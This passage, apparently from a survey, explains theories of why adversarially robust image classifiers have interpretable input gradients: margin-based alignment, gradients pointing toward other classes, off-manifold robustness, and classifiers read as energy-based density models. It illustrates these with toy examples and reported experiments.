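Next they split each score into two parts. A network built from linear layers and ReLU units (which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero) is linear plus a constant on each region where the same units are active. On such a region

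zᵢ(x) = ⟨x, ∇ₓzᵢ(x)⟩ + βᵢ(x), with βᵢ(x) = Σ bₖ · ∂zᵢ/∂bₖ,

where the bₖ are the network's bias terms, including the running means in batch normalisation. If all the biases are zero, the second part vanishes. The score is then simply the inner product of the image with its own gradient, as in the toy example.

Write j for the class that gives the minimum in ρ̃, g for the gradient of zᵢ, g† for the gradient of zᵢ − zⱼ, and β† for βᵢ − βⱼ. Substituting the decomposition into the linearised robustness gives

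ρ̃(x) = |⟨x, g†⟩ + β†| / ‖g†‖.

Splitting the sum and then replacing the direction of g† with that of g yields the main bound, their Theorem 2:

ρ̃(x) ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ · ‖g†/‖g†‖ − g/‖g‖‖ + |β†|/‖g†‖.

The second term measures how much the predicted class's gradient differs in direction from the gradient that separates that class from its closest rival. The third measures the influence of the biases. If both are small, an image far from the boundary must have high alignment.

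### Medians rise, but individual images disagree

Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks trained with the gradient-norm penalty instead of adversarial training, since varying the penalty's weight gives a series of increasingly robust networks. They trained 16 convolutional networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. For each network, they ran three ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 validation images and recorded how far each image had to move before the prediction changed.

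On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness, whichever attack was used to measure robustness. On MNIST, alignment also rose but then levelled off. On both datasets, linearised robustness correlated closely with the distance found by the strongest attack, so the linear approximation was good enough to rank images by robustness.

Within a single network, MNIST images with higher alignment were also further from the boundary. On ImageNet, alignment and distance from the boundary had no visible correlation in any of the networks, so we can't tell which of two photographs is harder to attack by comparing how closely each one's gradient resembles it.

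Because the bound is only an upper limit on robustness, an image with lower alignment can still be more robust than one with higher alignment. The bound limits how robust an image with low alignment can be only when the other two terms are small. It doesn't guarantee that an image with high alignment is robust, because the bias term may cancel most of the inner product. In the three-pixel classifier, the images (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) both satisfy the bound. The first has an alignment of 0.57 and is 0.07 from the boundary. The second, whose score is −1.4, has an alignment of only 0.03 but is 0.47 from the boundary.

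The size of the extra terms also accounts for the difference between the datasets. Etmann and colleagues dropped the step from g† to g and measured how much of the remaining bound came from the inner product instead of the biases. On ImageNet this share grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the networks became more robust. They conjecture that the penalty makes ImageNet networks more linear, so alignment rises both because the networks are more robust and because they are closer to the toy example in which alignment and robustness coincide. On MNIST the inner product dominated until median linearised robustness reached about 2.4, then its share of the score difference fell quickly from nearly 1 to below 0.5. Alignment levelled off at about the same point.

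On ImageNet, the median of ⟨x, g⟩ without the absolute value was close to zero, so the gradient of the predicted class's score pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. The values spread further in both directions as robustness increased. Like a saliency map of absolute values, α discards the sign.

Alignment also depends on how the pixels are stored, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we subtract 0.5 from every pixel before feeding the image to the three-pixel classifier, and adjust the constant so that every score stays the same. The constant becomes zero, and the first image's alignment falls from 0.57 to 0.07, even though its gradient, score and distance to the boundary haven't changed. Comparing α between networks is therefore safe only when they store pixels the same way.

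### Should the gradient copy the image or point to another class?

A viewer can learn little from a gradient that copies the image about what would change the classifier's answer. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, argue that a robust network's gradient should point in the direction Δx, from the image to the nearest example of the nearest other class. The gradient in the two-image example pointed this way because it was the difference between the images.

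Their first theorem generalises that example. Take two images of different classes and assume that the network is linear around both and that each image's class is the other's closest competitor. The two distances to the boundary then add up to

ρ(x₁) + ρ(x₂) = ‖x₂ − x₁‖ · cos φ,

where φ is the angle between x₂ − x₁ and the gradient of the score difference. In the two-image example this reads 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 × 1. A second theorem extends the relation to averages over a whole dataset, provided that its images can be paired off in this way with equal probabilities. The authors consider these assumptions unlikely to hold exactly for real photographs.

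They do hold, apart from local linearity, for an artificial dataset with two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1.0 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The most robust classifier puts its boundary halfway, at 1.15, and its gradients point straight in or out. The nearest example of the other class lies along the same line as the image itself, so the two theories agree here. (The spheres are awkward for a third idea, off-manifold robustness, because the robust gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which each class lies.)

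The measure is the average cosine between Δx and the gradient of a score difference, the closest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. Unlike α, it keeps its sign. Finding Δx for real images is hard, so the paper estimates it with image generators. For two-class data, a generator was trained to make the smallest change that turns one class into the other. For data with more classes, the method searches an existing generator's outputs for the image of the other class closest to x. On artificial data where the true direction is known, the first method's estimates had a cosine of 0.87 to 0.89 with that direction, and the second method's had a cosine of 0.66.

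The table compares this measure with α divided by the image's length, so that both are cosines. In each pair, the first number is for a standard network and the second for adversarially trained ones. The last two columns give each measure's correlation with robustness across networks.

| Dataset | Cosine with Δx | Cosine with the image | Correlation, Δx | Correlation, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
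| MNIST, digits 3 and 5 | 0.171 → 0.345 | 0.013 → 0.040 | 0.861 | 0.591 |
| MNIST, all digits | 0.075 → 0.181 | 0.038 → 0.043 | 0.897 | 0.185 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.016 → 0.081 | 0.002 → 0.023 | 0.280 | 0.656 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 → 0.041 | 0.008 → 0.031 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet | 0.000 → 0.008 | 0.001 → 0.015 | 0.670 | 0.426 |

Adversarial training raised both measures on every dataset. The gradients were closer to Δx than to the image on every dataset except ImageNet, where they were closer to the image. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suspect that their generator worked less well on ImageNet. The correlation for ImageNet is also based on only six networks.

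The cosines for photographs are tiny, though larger than chance. The robust networks' cosines are 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.015 on ImageNet, about two and seven times the average absolute cosine between a random direction and an image (0.014 and 0.002). But even 0.031 corresponds to an angle of more than 88 degrees, so a robust gradient that looks to a person like the photograph is still almost perpendicular to it in pixel space. Most of what people recognise in such a gradient, such as outlines, must come from something that neither cosine measures well.

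The comparison in the table is also imperfect. The images in these experiments had pixel values between −1 and 1, so the black background of an MNIST digit counts as −1 and dominates the image vector, which may explain why the image cosine does poorly on MNIST. The two directions also overlap, because Δx is the other image minus x, so a gradient that pointed exactly along −x would usually have a positive cosine with Δx. Replacing the closest wrong class with all the other wrong classes barely changed the average for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, from 0.041 to 0.038, so the measure may partly reflect a direction away from the current image that all the classes share.

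They also reversed the experiment and trained networks to align their gradients with Δx, without any attack during training. On MNIST, this raised the ℓ∞ budget needed to make the network misclassify half the test images from 0.171 to 0.325. Adversarial training raised the budget to 0.554, although the cosine between its gradients and Δx was 0.181, compared with 0.592 for the networks trained for alignment. Aligning the gradient therefore makes a network more robust, but adversarial training must also work in some other way, perhaps by making the network more linear around each image.

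### When each training image gets its own gradient

Bigolin Lanfredi's argument applies when images of two classes share a linear region. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study the opposite case, in which the network can treat every training image separately. They call a dataset sparse, relative to a family of networks, if the loss on each training image can change without affecting the loss on the others, even when the gradient at every image copies that image.

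They collect the score gradients of all the classes at an image x into a matrix, the Jacobian J, with one row per class. The network's output near x is Jx + b, where b is constant. They call a network normal-aligned if, at every training image x, J = c·xᵀ for some vector c with one entry per class. Every row of J is then a multiple of x, so J has rank one and the scores at x respond only to changes along x.

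Their first theorem is that such a network is optimal for a sparse dataset. When the loss is convex, non-negative and differentiable, and the sum of the squared entries of J and b must stay below a fixed limit at each training image, the network with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned. As in the two-pixel example, the loss depends on J only through Jx, so any part of a row that is perpendicular to x uses up the limit without lowering the loss. For cross-entropy with ten classes, the correct class's score gradient is a positive multiple of the image, and each wrong class's score gradient is a negative multiple one ninth as large.

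The argument may also explain why standard networks have noisy gradients. Suppose a row of J contains a component u perpendicular to x. This component has no effect on the output at x, so the loss on the unperturbed image does not penalise it. On a perturbed image x + δ, it changes the output by ⟨u, δ⟩, so the loss can penalise it. Random noise is enough for this, since the average squared change in output under weak Gaussian noise is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of J. This fits the earlier observation by Smilkov and colleagues that training on noisy images gives cleaner saliency maps.

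The second theorem limits how robust a linear model can be if it classifies x correctly and its constant terms are not too large. For every wrong class, the difference between its constant and the correct class's constant, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, must be at most λ. The decision boundary of such a model is at most ‖x‖ + λ away from x. Walker and colleagues conclude that the normal-aligned network from the first theorem reaches this maximum. For that network the ratio is always 1/‖x‖, so this conclusion holds when λ = 1/‖x‖. A larger λ would allow linear models with larger constants that are even more robust.

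The theorem needs a limit of this kind because a model with zero gradient and a constant answer is infinitely robust. The authors justify the limit by arguing that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, keeps the constants small, so the network needs a non-zero gradient to separate the classes. When they trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits with a very strong penalty on J, the gradients did shrink to zero and accuracy collapsed. The theorem covers only the linear approximation at training images, so it gives no guarantee for the network's true boundary or for new images.

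In their experiments, they measured alignment as the average absolute cosine between the training image and the input direction that changes the scores most. For a small network trained on 2,000 MNIST digits, alignment fell as they strengthened the data augmentation, which rotated and shifted the digits and added noise. For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, alignment rose with network size. Both results agree with the theory, since augmentation surrounds each image with neighbours that have to share its gradient, while a larger network can give more images their own gradient. But the augmentation experiment strengthened the rotations, shifts and noise together, and noise alone should increase alignment by the argument above.

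Alignment and robustness also increased together outside image classification. Walker and colleagues compared two versions of a kernel method on a large collection of tabular datasets. One version started from the covariance of the data to encourage alignment. It had higher alignment than the other (0.38 versus 0.31) and a lower share of successful attacks (68.3% versus 71.6%), but it was also less accurate (83.2% versus 84.9%).

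Sparsity is a doubtful assumption for the strongest image classifiers. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks trained on 500 million samples, so each image had many close neighbours. Exact alignment also conflicts with one of the main observations. If every class's score gradient were a multiple of the image, following the gradient for any target class could only strengthen or fade the image. But in experiments by Kaur and colleagues, following the gradient produced recognisable objects of the chosen class. The gradients of real robust networks must therefore contain components that are perpendicular to the image and differ between classes. The minimum-length argument for a single image doesn't explain why those components look like parts of objects.

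## Theory: robust gradients keep to the directions in which natural images vary

Photographs differ in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, but Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. If a robust network's gradient keeps to directions like these, a step along it changes a photograph in a way that photographs naturally vary, such as in the shape of an ear, and a person can recognise the change. Srinivas and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023, and it would account for what the single-image margin argument leaves unexplained.

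### Tangent and perpendicular directions

Suppose that natural images lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, the data manifold, inside the d-dimensional space of all possible pixel values. At an image x, the directions in which a small step stays close to this surface form the tangent space. Every vector splits into a part in the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. For the gradient g of an output f, such as the score of one class,

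g = g_on + g_off, and ‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖².

Srinivas and colleagues say that a network has on-manifold aligned gradients, with constant ρ₂, if the perpendicular part makes up at most a share ρ₂ of the squared length:

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ₂.

Their definition of off-manifold robustness uses noise instead. Add Gaussian noise u to the image and measure the average squared change in f. Then add only the perpendicular part of that noise, u_off, and measure again. The network is off-manifold robust, with constant ρ₁, if

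E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁.

Their first theorem states that these conditions are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, as the noise shrinks to zero. Small noise u changes f by about ⟨g, u⟩. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average of ⟨g, u⟩² is σ²‖g‖². Noise perpendicular to the manifold has zero inner product with g_on, so its average is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², the share in the first definition. With two pixels, a manifold along the first axis and a gradient of (3, 1), the averages are 10σ² and σ², so ρ₁ and ρ₂ both equal 0.1.

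The theorem describes one property in two ways but doesn't explain why a robust network should have it. For larger noise, the equivalence also requires the manifold to be fairly flat, because a long perpendicular step from a curved surface can end near a different image.

### What the best possible classifier would do

A Bayes-optimal classifier knows exactly how likely each image is within each class. If all classes are equally common, its probability for class i is p(x | i) divided by the sum of p(x | j) over all classes j. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

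∇ₓ log p(i | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | i) − Σ p(j | x) · ∇ₓ log p(x | j).

The vector ∇ₓ log p(x | i) is the score of the data distribution for class i, and it points towards more typical images of that class. The optimal gradient therefore points towards what is typical of class i, minus the average of what is typical of all the classes.

Srinivas and colleagues use this formula to argue that the optimal gradient contains nothing that the classes have in common. They divide the pixels of each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. If cats and dogs are photographed against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. If the score of the data distribution has the same distractor part d(x) for every class, the distractor part of the optimal gradient is d(x) − Σ p(j | x) · d(x) = 0, because the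 probabilities add up to one. They conclude in their second theorem that the optimal gradient lies on the "signal manifold". They then conjecture that gradients look meaningful exactly when they lie on this manifold, and that robust networks are robust to changes that leave the manifold.

The second theorem needs a stronger assumption than the paper's definition, which only requires that the distractor pixels, taken alone, carry no information about the class. Suppose an object pixel equals the label (+1 or −1) plus the brightness of the lighting and a little noise, and a background pixel shows only the lighting. The background pixel alone carries no information about the label. But the best classifier subtracts it from the object pixel to correct for the lighting, so its gradient is proportional to (1, −1) and gives the background as much weight as the object. The theorem holds if the distractor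 pixels add no information about the class once the object pixels are known.

The argument that the optimal gradient is tangent to the data manifold also has a gap. A distribution confined to the manifold has no density elsewhere, so the argument uses a slightly noisy version, which has a density everywhere. It then treats the score of the data distribution for each class as tangent to the manifold by definition. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) proved nearly the opposite for small noise. At a point just off the manifold, the score points straight back to it, because returning to the manifold raises the density far more than moving along it.

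The conclusion can still hold for a different reason. If all the classes lie in the same flat subspace and have the same noise, each class has the same perpendicular pull back towards it, and the subtraction in the formula cancels this pull exactly, just as it cancels a common background. If the classes lie on separate surfaces, like the concentric spheres of the previous section, the pulls differ and do not cancel.

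### Why an even penalty has uneven effects

Robust training methods do not know where the manifold is. The gradient-norm penalty, for instance, treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the rest of the training objective does not. The penalty splits into two parts,

λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²,

and the training images lie on the manifold, so fitting their labels requires the output to change along the manifold but not away from it. Reducing g_on makes the labels harder to fit, while reducing g_off costs nothing. The argument assumes that training can change the two parts independently, and it treats the data manifold and the signal manifold as one. The authors acknowledge that they have not proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

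For linear models with an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, we can prove it. Take two pixels and let all images lie on the line through t = (0.8, 0.6). The perpendicular direction is n = (−0.6, 0.8). Any weight vector can be written as w = a·t + b·n, and its score for the image t is a, whatever b is. Let t have the label +1 and −t the label −1, and minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the weights:

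(a − 1)² + λ(a² + b²).

The minimum is at a = 1/(1 + λ) and b = 0. Any positive λ removes the perpendicular part completely but only shrinks the useful part. With more images, the same reasoning gives w = Σ αᵢxᵢ, a weighted sum of the training images. So w lies in the span of the data, and a perturbation perpendicular to that span leaves the score unchanged.

Without the penalty, b keeps its initial value. If training starts at w = (0, 1), then a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. Gradient descent raises a to 1, which gives w = (0.32, 1.24). This classifier fits both labels perfectly, but the image t is only 0.78 from the decision boundary, whereas the distance would be 1 if b were 0.

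Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget also reduces b, because b, like the remainder u in the margin argument, makes w longer without raising the score.

The argument fails for an ℓ∞ budget, which favours a small ℓ1 norm instead. The weights that reach a score of 1 with the smallest ℓ1 norm are (1.25, 0), which have a perpendicular part of b = −0.75, so ℓ∞ training can favour weights outside the span of the data. Yet Tsipras and colleagues found recognisable gradients after ℓ∞ training too. *Persistent Classification* (2024) reports a more direct test on MNIST digits projected onto a 28-dimensional subspace. Networks adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 had gradients closer to the subspace than ordinary networks did, which the span argument can't explain as it stands.

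Keeping gradients in the subspace does not make a network very robust, either. In the same study, networks rewarded for on-subspace gradients but trained without attacks resisted attacks only slightly better than ordinary networks and much worse than adversarially trained ones. The definitions allow this because ρ₁ and ρ₂ are ratios, so multiplying f by 100 leaves both unchanged but makes every score change a hundred times as fast.

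### The weights that standard training leaves untouched

Melamed and colleagues proved that the leftover value of b in the two-pixel example has a counterpart in neural networks. They studied a network with one hidden layer,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

trained on images that all lie in a linear subspace. Only the weights wᵢ change during training. Each update to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training images, so it lies in the subspace. The perpendicular part of wᵢ therefore keeps its random starting value however long training continues, and the input gradient contains the sum of these leftovers over all the active neurons. This gives a concrete origin for at least some of the noise in standard gradients.

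With standard random initialisation, ℓ perpendicular directions out of d and a fraction q of the neurons active at the image, the length of the gradient's perpendicular part satisfies

√(qℓ / 2d) ≤ ‖g_off‖ ≤ √(2qℓ / d).

Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Suppose the images have 3,072 values and lie in a 216-dimensional subspace, and half of the neurons are active. The part of the gradient perpendicular to this subspace then has a length between 0.48 and 0.96, regardless of the labels or the number of training images. To first order, a perpendicular step of length 1 to 2 changes the output by 1. By comparison, an image with pixel values around 1 has a length of about 55.

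A long gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that moving along a single perpendicular direction can flip the label of any image in the subspace, with a step size that depends on the image. The proof requires many more perpendicular directions than neurons, so in the 216-dimensional example it covers only networks with at most eight hidden neurons. The bounds on the gradient don't have this limit.

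Smaller initial weights and weight decay both reduce the leftovers. Weight decay multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With ηλ = 0.0001, only 0.7% remains after 50,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. As they reduced the first layer's initial weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the subspace needed larger perturbations, but attacks within the subspace became hardly any harder.

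These theorems concern flat subspaces and shallow networks, and none covers adversarial training. Adversarial training probably differs because its perturbed images leave the subspace, so training also updates the weights perpendicular to it. Melamed and colleagues leave the case of curved manifolds open.

### How Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea

The data manifold of real photographs is unknown, so the tests rely on estimates. Srinivas and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. Small changes to these numbers alter the reconstruction, and the directions of those alterations give an estimate of the tangent space at that image. They then perturbed images by a fixed ℓ2 length in random tangent or perpendicular directions and measured how far the classifier's outputs moved. They tested ResNet-18s (18-layer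 convolutional networks) trained with the gradient-norm penalty, randomised smoothing or ℓ2 adversarial training at many strengths, with ten random seeds each. Their supplement covers a fourth method, which penalises changes in the output under Gaussian noise.

The results fall into three regimes:

- Under weak robustness, networks are accurate but more sensitive to perpendicular perturbations than to tangent ones. Strengthening the robustness term lowers the perpendicular sensitivity and leaves the tangent sensitivity roughly constant.
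- The "Bayes-aligned" regime begins when perpendicular sensitivity falls below tangent sensitivity. The networks are still accurate, and their gradients look most meaningful.
- Under excessive robustness, tangent sensitivity falls as well, and accuracy drops steeply with it.

The penalty argument predicts this order, since removing the perpendicular part doesn't reduce accuracy but removing the tangent part does. The order also appeared with every training method, so it does not depend on PGD.

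But the test for off-manifold robustness in these experiments is much easier to pass than the formal definition suggests. The definition uses noise of equal strength in every direction, so about 96% of the noise's squared length is perpendicular to the manifold, because 2,944 of the 3,072 directions are. The experiments used tangent and perpendicular perturbations of the same length. To first order, the perpendicular perturbation then has the smaller effect if more than 128/3,072, or about 4%, of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space. A network could therefore pass with 90% of its squared gradient length off the manifold.

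### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

To measure whether gradients look meaningful, the authors would have liked to compare them with the gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which nobody has. They used the score of the data distribution instead, estimated with the diffusion models of *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). Such a model contains a denoiser D(x, σ), which estimates the clean image behind noise of standard deviation σ. The estimate is

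∇ₓ log p(x; σ) ≈ (D(x, σ) − x) / σ².

If the denoiser would brighten a pixel by 0.1 at σ = 0.5, the estimate for that pixel is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

They compared the two pictures with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It passes both images through a trained image classifier, here AlexNet, and compares the internal activations F instead of the pixels:

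LPIPS(a, b) = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (F(a) − F(b))‖².

Here ⊙ multiplies each channel of the activations by its own weight. The researchers who introduced LPIPS fitted the weights w to human judgements of which images look more alike. Lower LPIPS values mean greater similarity, so Srinivas and colleagues plot 1 − LPIPS.

On CIFAR-10, the peak in similarity described earlier falls in the Bayes-aligned regime for all three robustness methods. For pre-trained ImageNet networks, similarity rose with robustness. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, where excessively robust networks were also trained, both similarity and accuracy eventually fell. In a separate test, a robust network reacted relatively little to noise on an irrelevant letter placed beside an MNIST digit.

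The diffusion model is an indirect standard for several reasons. The score of the data distribution includes the background, which the theory says the optimal gradient should leave out. The paper justifies the substitution by saying that both vectors lie on the same manifold, but a theorem by Stanczuk and colleagues contradicts this for small noise. The paper's noise levels, σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on the reduced ImageNet, are not small, so the theorem can't be used to determine how much of the estimated score is perpendicular to the manifold. These values were chosen because the estimates looked best, although this was done before any similarities were measured. LPIPS is also based on human judgments of photographs, not of pictures of gradients.

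### Why similarity peaks and then falls

The peak is evidence against the idea that a larger margin always makes gradients more recognisable, because the most robust networks would then have the clearest gradients. It doesn't refute the margin theory, though. A network that reacts to almost nothing has short gradients, but the differences between its class scores are also small, so its margin need not be large. The similarity to a diffusion model is also a different quantity from the alignment α that Etmann and colleagues measured.

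A small linear model reproduces the peak. The label is y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.01. A third input is zero in all the data. The ideal gradient is (1, 1, 0). Gradient descent minimizes half the squared error plus ½λ‖w‖², starting with a weight of 1 on the third input and stopping when the step size times the number of steps reaches 1,000.

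| Penalty λ | Weights after training | Cosine with the ideal gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00, 1.00) | 0.82 |
| 0.003 | (1.00, 0.77, 0.05) | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | (0.91, 0.09, 0.00) | 0.77 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.01, 0.00) | 0.72 |

Without a penalty, the leftover perpendicular component distorts the gradient. A strong penalty removes that component but also suppresses x₂, which matters as much per unit as x₁ but varies less in the data. In an image, this would be like losing fine detail while keeping broad patches of light and dark.

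The gradients in the last two rows lie entirely in the data's subspace, yet they match the ideal gradient less well than the gradient of the network trained without a penalty. Off-manifold robustness can therefore explain the rise in similarity, but explaining the fall requires the other half of the theory, the comparison with the optimal classifier. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that, in practice, robustness training should not make a network less sensitive than the optimal classifier. They add that current robustness benchmarks do not distinguish between the two kinds of sensitivity.

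### How much of a robust gradient is really on the manifold

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the share on data with a known manifold. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST and used it to generate 32 × 32 digits from 10 numbers each, so they could calculate the tangent space at each image exactly. They then projected the gradient of the predicted class's score onto the tangent space and divided the projection's length by the gradient's length. The share averaged 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for an ℓ2 adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. Adversarial training also raised the share on the other datasets they tested, although they had to estimate the tangent space for photographs.

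Squaring these lengths gives a rough ρ₂ of 0.90 for the standard network and 0.54 for the robust one, so even on this simple manifold, more than half of the robust gradient's squared length is perpendicular. The robust gradient can fairly be said to keep to the manifold only when sensitivity is compared per direction, since there are just 10 tangent directions and 1,014 perpendicular ones. The average squared sensitivity in a tangent direction is about 87 times that in a perpendicular one for the robust network, and about 11 times for the standard network.

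Later papers sometimes build on the stronger reading. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) says that off-manifold robustness forces gradients to lie approximately in the tangent space, and it uses adversarially trained networks to define paths between images that follow the manifold.

In the standard network, the share started at chance level, rose quickly during training, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline. Frozen starting weights cannot fully explain the decline, because their effect would be most visible at the beginning. On a curved manifold, fitting the labels may itself make the network more sensitive to changes perpendicular to the manifold.

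Bordt and colleagues also asked people whether the tangent or perpendicular part of saliency maps for the digits looked more structured, without telling them what the pictures were. In 600 comparisons, participants chose the tangent part 580 times and never chose the perpendicular part. This supports the link between the manifold and what people recognise, but a random tangent vector also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the network. Lying in the tangent space can therefore explain why a gradient looks like part of an image, but it can't show that the gradient is the right edit for a particular class.

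The theory also concerns only small steps from natural images. Salvatore and colleagues studied the inputs that a CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled these inputs by following the gradient from random noise, then counted the directions in which the samples varied appreciably. There were about 3,060 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. Most of the samples still looked like noise, even for robust networks. This is consistent with off-manifold robustness, because a network that ignores perpendicular changes can stay confident far from the manifold, but it means that a robust network has not learned where the manifold ends.

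### An experiment that would separate the two theories

The margin theory for a single image predicts a gradient that copies the image x, while the manifold theory predicts a gradient in the tangent space at x. These predictions are hard to tell apart on ordinary datasets. If images vary in contrast, making an image slightly stronger or fainter gives another plausible image, so the direction x is partly tangent. In the two-pixel example, x and the tangent direction are identical.

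Rescaling every image to the same Euclidean length would make it possible to distinguish gradients that copy the image from gradients that follow the manifold. The images would all lie on a sphere, so small steps along the manifold could not change their length, and every tangent direction at an image x would be perpendicular to x. A gradient that copied the image would therefore have no component along the manifold. The generated digits of Bordt and colleagues would suit this test because their tangent spaces are known and can be recalculated after rescaling. The networks would need bias terms, because the gradient of a ReLU network without them has to copy the image to some extent.

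The experiment would train such networks with increasing ℓ2 budgets and measure how much of the squared gradient length lies along x and how much lies in the tangent space. It should use the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores, since that difference determines whether an attack succeeds. If the share along x grows with the budget, that would support the margin theory, whereas growth in the tangent share instead would support the manifold theory. The experiment should also vary the number of training images, because Walker and colleagues' argument for copying depends on each image having its own gradient. Copying might therefore appear with a few hundred digits but be replaced by tangent gradients with many thousands.

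## Theory and test: robust classifiers as rough models of the image distribution

Off-manifold robustness can explain why a robust gradient looks like part of an image, but not why following that gradient for hundreds of steps builds up an object of the chosen class. Another proposal is that the class scores also describe how probable each image is. The gradient would then lead from unusual images of a class to typical ones, much as an image generator does. Researchers can test this proposal, which rests on a short mathematical argument, by generating images.

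### A density hidden in the class scores

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, reinterpret the scores of an ordinary classifier as a joint density over images and labels:

p(x, k) = exp(z_k(x)) / Z.

The constant Z is the sum of exp(z_k(x)) over all classes and all possible images, so that the probabilities add up to one. Summing p(x, k) over the classes gives the density of the image alone, p(x) = Σ exp(z_k(x)) / Z. Dividing p(x, k) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax probability of class k. Any classifier can therefore be reinterpreted this way without changing its weights. Such models are called energy-based, and the energy is the negative logarithm of the density before division by Z.

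Nobody can compute Z for images, but it doesn't depend on x, so it disappears when we differentiate:

∇ₓ log p(x | k) = ∇ₓz_k(x),

∇ₓ log p(x) = Σ p(k | x) · ∇ₓz_k(x), summed over all classes k.

On this reading, the gradient of a class score is the gradient of the log-density of images in that class, which is what a diffusion model estimates. The loss gradient is the gradient of the log-density of all images minus the gradient of the log-density of images in the correct class. A step against the loss gradient therefore makes an image more typical of its class relative to images in general.

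This would explain the similarity that Srinivas and colleagues measured between robust gradients and a diffusion model's output. But the same equations define a density for every classifier, including a standard network whose gradients look like noise, and that density may fit real images badly. The theory does not yet explain why adversarial training should improve the fit.

### Adversarial examples as negative samples

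To fit a density, training has to raise it at real images and lower it elsewhere. Write F(x) for log Σ exp(z_k(x)), the log-density without its constant. The derivative of the log-density of a real image x with respect to the weights θ is

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = ∂F(x)/∂θ − E[∂F(x′)/∂θ],

where x′ is drawn from the model's own density. The images x′ are negative samples. If the model currently gives noise a high density, noise turns up among its samples, and training lowers the density there.

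Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network this way while also training it to classify. Before each weight update, they took 20 gradient steps that raised F, adding a little random noise at each step. The steps usually started from images made earlier in training, but 5% of the time they started from uniform noise. At their step size, an exact sampler would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.41. They used 0.01, so their sampling is nearly plain gradient ascent and closely resembles an adversarial attack.

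Grathwohl and colleagues point out this resemblance. Adversarial training also follows an input gradient to an image that strongly activates some output, then adjusts the weights to weaken that activation. But the two methods treat the resulting image differently. Suppose a network with three classes gives a perturbed image of class 1 the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The table shows how strongly training pushes each score up or down at that image.

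| How training uses the image | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example labelled class 1 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Negative sample for the density | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −1 |

An adversarial example is thus a negative sample for the wrong classes but a positive one for the correct class, so adversarial training shifts density from one class to another without directly lowering the total. Negative samples that start from noise can lie anywhere, but adversarial examples stay within the perturbation budget around real images, so the network gets no training on images far from the data.

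Grathwohl and colleagues also compare gradient penalties to score matching, an older method for fitting densities. Score matching minimises the average, over real images, of ½‖∇ₓ log p‖² plus the sum of the second derivatives of log p. A gradient penalty resembles the first term, and minimising that term alone would give a flat density. The second term makes the density peak at the data, but the gradient penalty has no such term.

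Better evidence supports the reverse effect, that fitting a density makes a classifier more robust. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained network had 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture trained only to classify. It resisted PGD much better than the standard network under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, although at many budgets it was less robust than adversarially trained networks. Joint training was unstable and regularly diverged. The result shows that the two goals are related, but the theory depends on robustness leading to a good density.

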